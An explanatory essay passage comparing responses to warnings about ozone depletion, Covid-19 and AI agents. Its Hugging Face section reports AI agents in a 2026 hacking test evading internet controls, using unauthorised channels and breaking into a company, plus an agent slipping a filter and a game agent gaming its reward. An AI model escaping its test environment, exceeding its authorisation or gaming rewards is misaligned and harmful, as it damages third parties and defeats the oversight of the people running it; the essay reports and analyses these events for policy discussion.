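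The historical evidence so far supports the optimists. Labour has received about 60 per cent of US national income for over a century, despite large changes in technology, and most of the forecasters Mittal and colleagues surveyed expected labour force participation to fall only slightly by 2030. Kulveit and colleagues reply that earlier machines took over narrow tasks, so people could move to others, whereas AI may learn the new tasks too. People may still prefer a human nurse or priest when a machine is cheaper, but it is unclear how many jobs such preferences could support.

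### Whether owners and voters would stay in charge

People can have power without working. A retired person with savings and a vote, for example, has some influence. Shareholders own the companies that use AI, voters choose governments, and the law could forbid AI systems from owning anything.

Kulveit and colleagues cite Beren Millidge, who argues that ownership does not preserve power when technology changes quickly. England's landed aristocracy began the industrial revolution in a strong position but lost power to entrepreneurs who outcompeted it. But the entrepreneurs were people who could own factories and enter parliament, so the example doesn't show how power would pass to machines without legal rights.

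People could keep legal control over decisions but lose the ability to exercise it well. A minister may have the right to reject an AI system's advice, but she has little basis for doing so if no one on her staff can understand the issue without AI. This is a good reason to preserve human expertise in government, and voters may still be able to demand that.

### Whether people could build AI that serves them

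Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute agrees that AI itself will win if the current race continues, but he argues in *Keep the Future Human* (2025) that governments can still prevent this. He proposes legal limits on the computing power that companies use to train and run AI. He thinks governments could enforce these limits because only a handful of companies make the specialised chips. Developers could still build what he calls Tool AI, which may be very capable but does not combine high autonomy, broad abilities and superhuman intelligence.

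Even a simple system may not do what its designers meant. Hendrycks describes an AI agent that developers trained to get a high score in a boat-racing game. Instead of finishing the race, the agent went in circles, repeatedly hitting the same three targets, and scored more points even though its boat crashed and caught fire. Better training could correct that mistake, but not the problem in Aspen's market, where the AI did exactly what the insurers wanted. Kulveit and colleagues therefore argue that obedient AI is not enough, because competition also limits what its owners can ask it to do without falling behind.

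Aguirre's limits would address this by restricting every competitor at once. He calls political and social will the missing ingredient, and expects it to come, "if it comes in time", from many people realising what AI development implies. Like any other solution, the limits could therefore come too late, unless governments act before most people feel they have lost something.

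## Cases: how warnings about ozone, Covid-19 and AI agents were acted on

Governments sometimes restrict a profitable product before anyone has proved it harmful. In 1987 they agreed to halve production of chemicals that scientists suspected of destroying the ozone layer. But in early 2020 the United States took strict measures against Covid-19 only once it was spreading fast. After AI agents broke into the company Hugging Face in July 2026, AI companies paused some of their work within weeks, but by early December Congress had passed no law on the safety of advanced AI.

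| | Ozone | Covid-19 in the US | AI agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts first warned | 1974 | January 2020 | 2014 or earlier |
| Wide acceptance | 1985 to 1988 | Mid-March 2020 | Partial by autumn 2026 |
| First binding measure | Late 1970s in the US, 1989 worldwide | February 2020 (travel), March (closures) | January 2026 (California) |
| In time? | Too late to prevent the Antarctic hole, but early enough for recovery | Too late for the first wave | Unknown |

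### A treaty before the proof

Manufacturers used chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in refrigerators, spray cans and foam because they were cheap, non-toxic and non-flammable. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued that CFCs drift up to the stratosphere, where radiation breaks them down and releases chlorine. The chlorine survives its reaction with ozone, so a single atom can destroy many ozone molecules. With less ozone, more cancer-causing ultraviolet radiation would reach the ground.

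*There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) describes how American consumers and companies reacted to warnings about ozone before the federal government did. In 1975 Johnson Wax, a maker of household products, announced that it would stop using CFCs in spray cans, and other large companies followed. Oregon banned CFCs in spray cans, and federal restrictions came later in the decade. DuPont, the largest CFC producer, asked Congress to wait two or three years for better evidence, but promised to stop production if credible research showed a significant threat.

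In 1977 Congress gave the Environmental Protection Agency power to regulate any substance that "may reasonably be anticipated" to damage the stratosphere and endanger health. Benedick (2005), the chief American negotiator on ozone, points out in *The Case of the Montreal Protocol* that this standard did not require proof.

The effort stalled in the early 1980s, when the National Academy of Sciences cut its estimate of future ozone loss from well over 10 per cent to between 2 and 4 per cent. The public had lost interest once CFCs were removed from spray cans, and growing use of CFCs in refrigeration, car air conditioning and foam offset the earlier fall. Governments signed the Vienna Convention in 1985, but IISD's *Healing the Ozone Layer Through Diplomacy* notes that it covered research and monitoring and contained no controls on CFCs.

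British scientists reported in the same year that springtime ozone over Antarctica was about 40 per cent lower than in the 1960s. No model had predicted this. According to Benedick, the team hesitated to publish because the result seemed too fantastic. American and Japanese satellites had not revealed the drop because their computers automatically rejected readings so far below the expected range. Chlorine levels over Antarctica had tripled without any visible effect before the ozone suddenly collapsed.

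In September 1987, governments signed the Montreal Protocol and agreed to halve CFC production by 2000, although much was still unproven. Thirty years of measurements had shown no statistically significant ozone loss over the middle latitudes, and the available readings of ultraviolet radiation at ground level had fallen. Most scientists considered the Antarctic ozone hole an anomaly that might have natural causes. Proof that CFCs were responsible came in March 1988, six months after the signing and ten months before the treaty took effect. In 1990, governments agreed to end CFC production entirely.

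Benedick has an interest in presenting the treaty as a triumph of diplomacy, but Maxwell and Briscoe, who give business much more credit, agree that the science was uncertain when governments signed. Because of this uncertainty, the negotiators started with a partial cut and set up expert panels to review the evidence, so that governments could tighten the limits later.

### Why DuPont changed sides

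By the 1980s CFCs had become a poor business. The loss of the spray-can market left American producers with too much capacity, and their prices hardly rose in real terms for over a decade. DuPont had identified possible substitutes. In 1980 it patented a process for making the most important one, HFC-134a, according to the environmental news site Dialogue Earth. But customers had no reason to buy the more expensive substitutes while CFCs were legal, so DuPont stopped funding the research.

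International limits on CFCs would create the market that CFC substitutes lacked. Maxwell and Briscoe report that the substitutes were likely to sell for five to ten times as much as the main CFCs, and that most buyers would hardly notice the increase. If a $500 refrigerator contained $2 worth of CFCs and the replacement cost eight times as much, the refrigerator would cost $14 more, or about 3 per cent.

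DuPont also expected strict American regulation if it did nothing, and an international treaty would bind its European rivals too. In September 1986 an alliance of about 500 American producers and users accepted international controls, and DuPont announced that it did too. It still denied that there was an emergency. The Centre for Public Impact's *The Montreal Protocol* quotes a letter to the Senate in which Richard Heckert, then DuPont's chairman, saw no need for "dramatic CFC emission reductions". Within a week of the March 1988 findings, DuPont said it would stop making CFCs.

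Scholars disagree about what else drove the treaty. Pielke (2012) argues that public opinion was not an important cause. He rejects the usual story, in which scientists became certain, the public demanded action, governments signed a treaty and companies then invented substitutes. Maxwell and Briscoe think the frightening image of a hole in the sky mattered a great deal as a political trigger, even if it was not scientific proof. On either account, governments agreed to the treaty before there was scientific proof, but after DuPont had found a substitute.

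AI companies have no obvious equivalent of HFC-134a, which chemical companies could sell in place of CFCs. Anthony Aguirre's Tool AI is one candidate, but a company that gave up its most capable systems would expect to lose income. Maxwell and Briscoe warned that climate policy would lack the advantages of ozone policy because its costs would fall on a few industries while its benefits would be spread widely. Slowing AI would distribute costs and benefits in the same way.

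CFCs stay in the atmosphere for decades, so the treaty could not undo the damage quickly. ADST, an archive of American diplomacy, cites projections that the ozone layer will return to its 1980 level between 2050 and 2070. The treaty took effect nearly 15 years after Molina and Rowland's paper. Recovery was still possible partly because CFC production was growing by only a few per cent a year.

### Covid-19 and the cost of a week

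Governments had weeks to act on warnings about Covid-19. The United States reported its first imported case on 20 January 2020, and ten days later the World Health Organization declared an international emergency. From early February the US refused entry to most foreign travellers who had recently been in China. It declared a national emergency on 13 March, nearly eight weeks after the first case. Britain began to close schools and public places on 20 March, according to *Better strategies for containing COVID-19 pandemic*.

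Delay costs more when a danger grows exponentially, because every new case can cause further cases. Let *λ* be the number of people each infected person infects per day, and *μ* the share of infected people who recover each day. Early in an outbreak, the number of infected people after *t* days is about

*I(t) = I(0) × e^((λ − μ)t)*

*Inferring change points in the spread of COVID-19* estimated a spreading rate (*λ*) of 0.41 per day and a recovery rate (*μ*) of 0.12 per day for the first phase of the German outbreak, so the number of infected people doubled about every 2.4 days. At that rate, 1,000 infected people become about 7,600 after one week of delay and 58,000 after two, so the first week adds 6,600 people and the second adds about 50,000. If the total had instead grown by a constant 290 people a day, each week would have added about 2,000.

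*Transmission dynamics model and the coronavirus disease 2019 epidemic*, a review, describes a model of China's outbreak with a similar result. In the model, China would have had about 41,000 cases by the end of April if it had acted five days earlier, and about 352,000 if it had acted five days later.

Pei, Kandula and Shaman's *Differential effects of intervention timing on COVID-19 spread in the United States* (2020) used reported cases and data on people's movements to reconstruct how fast the virus spread in American counties, then simulated the effect of introducing the same measures earlier. In the preprint, acting one week earlier would have prevented 62 per cent of reported infections (95 per cent interval 55 to 68) and 55 per cent of reported deaths (46 to 62) by early May. These figures are from the Alliance for Pandemic Preparedness' summary, *Differential Effects of Intervention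 Timing on COVID-19 Spread in the United States* (2020), though it describes the change as one to two weeks. The published version estimated that acting two weeks earlier might have saved more than 59,000 lives, according to the American Association for the Advancement of Science's *59,000 US Lives May Have Been Saved If Social Distancing Were Implemented*.

If 62 per cent of infections were avoidable, the delay made the total about 2.6 times as large (1 ÷ 0.38). An outbreak that doubles every five days grows by about the same factor in a week, so a week's delay greatly increased infections even where growth was much slower than Germany's.

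The precise figures are less certain than the intervals suggest. Johns Hopkins' *Differential Effects of Intervention Timing on COVID-19 Spread in the United States* objected that the preprint combined different measures and that its results apply mainly to dense cities. *Evaluating the impact of stay-at-home orders* found that the exact date of an order had only a modest effect on how soon cases and deaths peaked, although regions that acted late took much longer to reach their peak. This result does not contradict Pei and colleagues, because the time to a peak is a different outcome from the number of deaths.

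The simulation also assumes that Americans would have changed their behaviour just as much a week earlier. On 6 March the country had only a few hundred confirmed cases. Officials would have had to close schools and businesses over a danger that most people could not yet see, and some would probably have refused to comply.

The comparison with Covid-19 may not hold for AI. The length of task that AI can complete has doubled every few months, but nobody has shown that the harm AI could do grows at the same rate.

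### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI traced the behaviour behind the attack on Hugging Face to May 2026, more than two months earlier, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company had missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and escaping their test environments.

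In July OpenAI was testing how well several models could hack, with their safeguards reduced. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the agents got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet, communicated through unauthorised channels, exploited flaws in shared systems and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. METR found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part.

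OpenAI first reported that the agents were trying to steal the answers to the test, while METR concluded that they were mainly trying to find out how the scoring worked. The attack is good evidence that capable agents may break rules and cause harm in pursuit of an ordinary goal. It is weak evidence that AI will try to take over, because the agents do not seem to have been seeking power.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Kind of act |
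|---|---|---|
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its agents' role | Voluntary |
| 23 July | Two House members introduce the AI Kill Switch Act | Proposed law |
| 30 July | Anthropic discloses break-ins by its own models | Voluntary |
| 18 August | OpenAI announces a two-week pause in some training | Voluntary |
| 3 September | OpenAI begins to release GPT-6 Astra | |
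| By 25 September | OpenAI announces a broader pause | Voluntary |
| 28 September | News reports say OpenAI has shelved GPT-6.1 Astra | Voluntary |
| 29 September | Six companies sign the White House Accord | Voluntary |
| 3 November | Democrats win both houses of Congress | |
| 18 November | OpenAI releases GPT-6.2 Astra | |
| 3 December | Officials and companies set dates under the Accord | Voluntary |

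OpenAI (2026) disclosed its agents' role five days after Hugging Face reported the attack. On 26 August it published a 37-page report, and the independent groups METR and Redwood Research published a 91-page analysis. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI had asked the two groups to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. Their investigation therefore did not cover the weeks in which OpenAI missed the warning signs.

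The attack on Hugging Face was an unusually serious example of a problem that researchers already knew about. Anthropic's models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests dating back to April, according to the news agency Anadolu. Reuters reported a fourth case in September. METR had also documented dozens of incidents across all the major AI companies, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

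### Pauses and a shelved release

In August, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward, for models it planned to release, and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. At the end of August, Anthropic said it had stopped outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. Six days after restarting its largest run, OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra, the first model it had placed at the "Critical" level for hacking ability.

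On 20 September an OpenAI agent in training got past a filter and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI then stopped that training run and paused all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to incidents over the summer in which OpenAI's agents had probed US government websites. Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, due in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do.

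These decisions slowed OpenAI down in a competitive market, so they were more than symbolic. But the September incident suggests that the August pause had not solved the problem, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra only seven weeks after reports that it had shelved GPT-6.1.

### Voluntary promises and binding laws

The White House Accord commits OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI to measures such as internal and external safety audits. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) describes these measures as largely voluntary. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies are to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. A company that misses a deadline faces no legal penalty, but outsiders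 can see that it was missed.

Several safeguards were under way before the attack. An executive order in June called for a voluntary framework with AI developers, according to Jones Walker's *AI After The Midterms, Or "What Divided Government Changes For Companies"* (2026). Most of the binding measures came from the states. Tam, in *United States*, lists a California law, in force since January 2026, that requires large developers to publish safety plans and report critical incidents. New York's law takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028. California and New York adopted their laws before July, so neither is evidence that the attack led to action. The same is true of the European Union's new enforcement powers under the AI Act.

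The AI Kill Switch Act looks most like a direct response to the attack, since Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it two days after OpenAI's disclosure. It would let the Department of Homeland Security order companies to slow or shut down the most powerful systems, with fines of up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. But according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the bill covers only systems that companies offer to others, and only incidents outside structured testing. It might not have applied to the attack, which began during a test and involved a model that OpenAI had not released.

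Congress also changed direction on state laws. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan proposed overriding state AI rules for three years. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a September Senate draft that would still have overridden state laws, but would also have let the government block unsafe models. By December, none of the three leading bills would override stronger state laws. The incidents and the election may both have contributed to this change.

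### After the midterms

Democrats won at least 259 of the 435 seats in the House of Representatives and 56 of the 100 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). If everyone voted and all Democrats agreed, they would need four Republican senators to pass most bills, which require 60 votes in the Senate. Overriding a presidential veto takes two-thirds of both houses, so they would need 11 Republican senators and up to 31 Republicans in the House.

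President Trump has given little sign that he would sign a strict law. In October he announced a group to oversee AI policy (CBS News, *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*, 2026). The Justice Department then set up its own task force, whose duties include promoting innovation "without burdensome regulation", according to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force*. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, Londono (2026) welcomes the threat of a veto because it could lead to lighter rules that address the main dangers without holding back innovation.

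In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compare the three leading proposals: the SAFE AI Act, the MONITOR Act and a revised version of Trahan's FRONTIER Act. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. MONITOR would require approval before each release. SAFE, which they consider the strongest, would place government evaluators inside companies. It would also let the government limit how fast a company's models improve and require human oversight, which could amount to a ban on fully automated AI research.

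SAFE is the only one of the three with a Republican sponsor. Its emergency power to halt development would apply almost immediately, but most of its other measures would not take effect for 18 months. Even if Trump signed it in January 2027, those measures would not start until the middle of 2028. The AI Futures Project expects a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless someone slows development.

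Congress can do some things without the president. National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* reports that senior House Democrats have asked five AI companies to report safety incidents within 48 hours of detecting them. In January they will gain the power to demand documents and testimony. But they have reasons to investigate the industry besides the attack on Hugging Face, including a scandal over Nvidia and chip sales to China.

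### Whether 2026 was a warning shot that worked

Ajeya Cotra, who took part in the investigation by METR and Redwood, wrote on her blog Planned Obsolescence that the attack was a major warning shot and might be the last one. A warning shot can work by persuading people of a danger or by leading them to reduce it.

Within weeks of the attack, OpenAI and Anthropic paused some of their work, and OpenAI allowed outsiders to study its failure. Politicians from both parties proposed shutdown powers, and by December Congress had detailed bills. Not long before, according to Hashim and colleagues, politicians had offered only vague statements. Nat Purser, who works for an organisation that supports compulsory audits, told AP that she was more optimistic about federal rules than a year earlier. Phil Aroneanu, who leads a campaign to halt frontier AI development, expects opposition to regulation to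 collapse suddenly once it starts to weaken, much as a crowd's behaviour can change in Granovetter's model.

But the pauses were short, and companies kept releasing stronger models. METR found in November that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed over the past year. Poll results barely changed, the president resisted binding rules, and Congress had passed none of the bills. OpenAI had ignored earlier, smaller warnings, which suggests that a company can overlook a danger until it causes a public incident.

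On the evidence up to early December, the companies and some legislators had responded to the warning, but it had not yet led to binding federal limits. It is too early to call the warning a failure for that reason, because less than five months had passed since the attack, and governments took more than two years to get from the report of the ozone hole to the Montreal Protocol. Whether a similar delay would be acceptable for AI depends on how fast AI improves. If Cotra is right that there may be no further warning, legislators may have to set binding limits without another public shock to prompt them.

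### What three cases cannot prove

Like the examples that Katja Grace and her critics chose, these famous cases cannot show how often people act in time. They also differ in too many ways for a comparison to show which difference mattered most, and the AI case has no outcome yet. For example, the ozone negotiators faced a slow danger, dealt with only a few large producers and had a substitute available, and any one of these alone might have made agreement possible.

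Luck also played a part. Benedick says the researchers who discovered the threat to the ozone layer were not looking for one. Without their curiosity, the world might have learned of it too late.

A danger averted early may be forgotten, or later look like a false alarm. If every government had banned CFCs in 1975, there might never have been an ozone hole, and people might now remember the ban as an expensive measure against a harmless chemical. DuPont saw the American restrictions on spray cans in much this way. According to Maxwell and Briscoe, the company believed it had suffered heavily because environmental activists had distorted the public's view of the danger.
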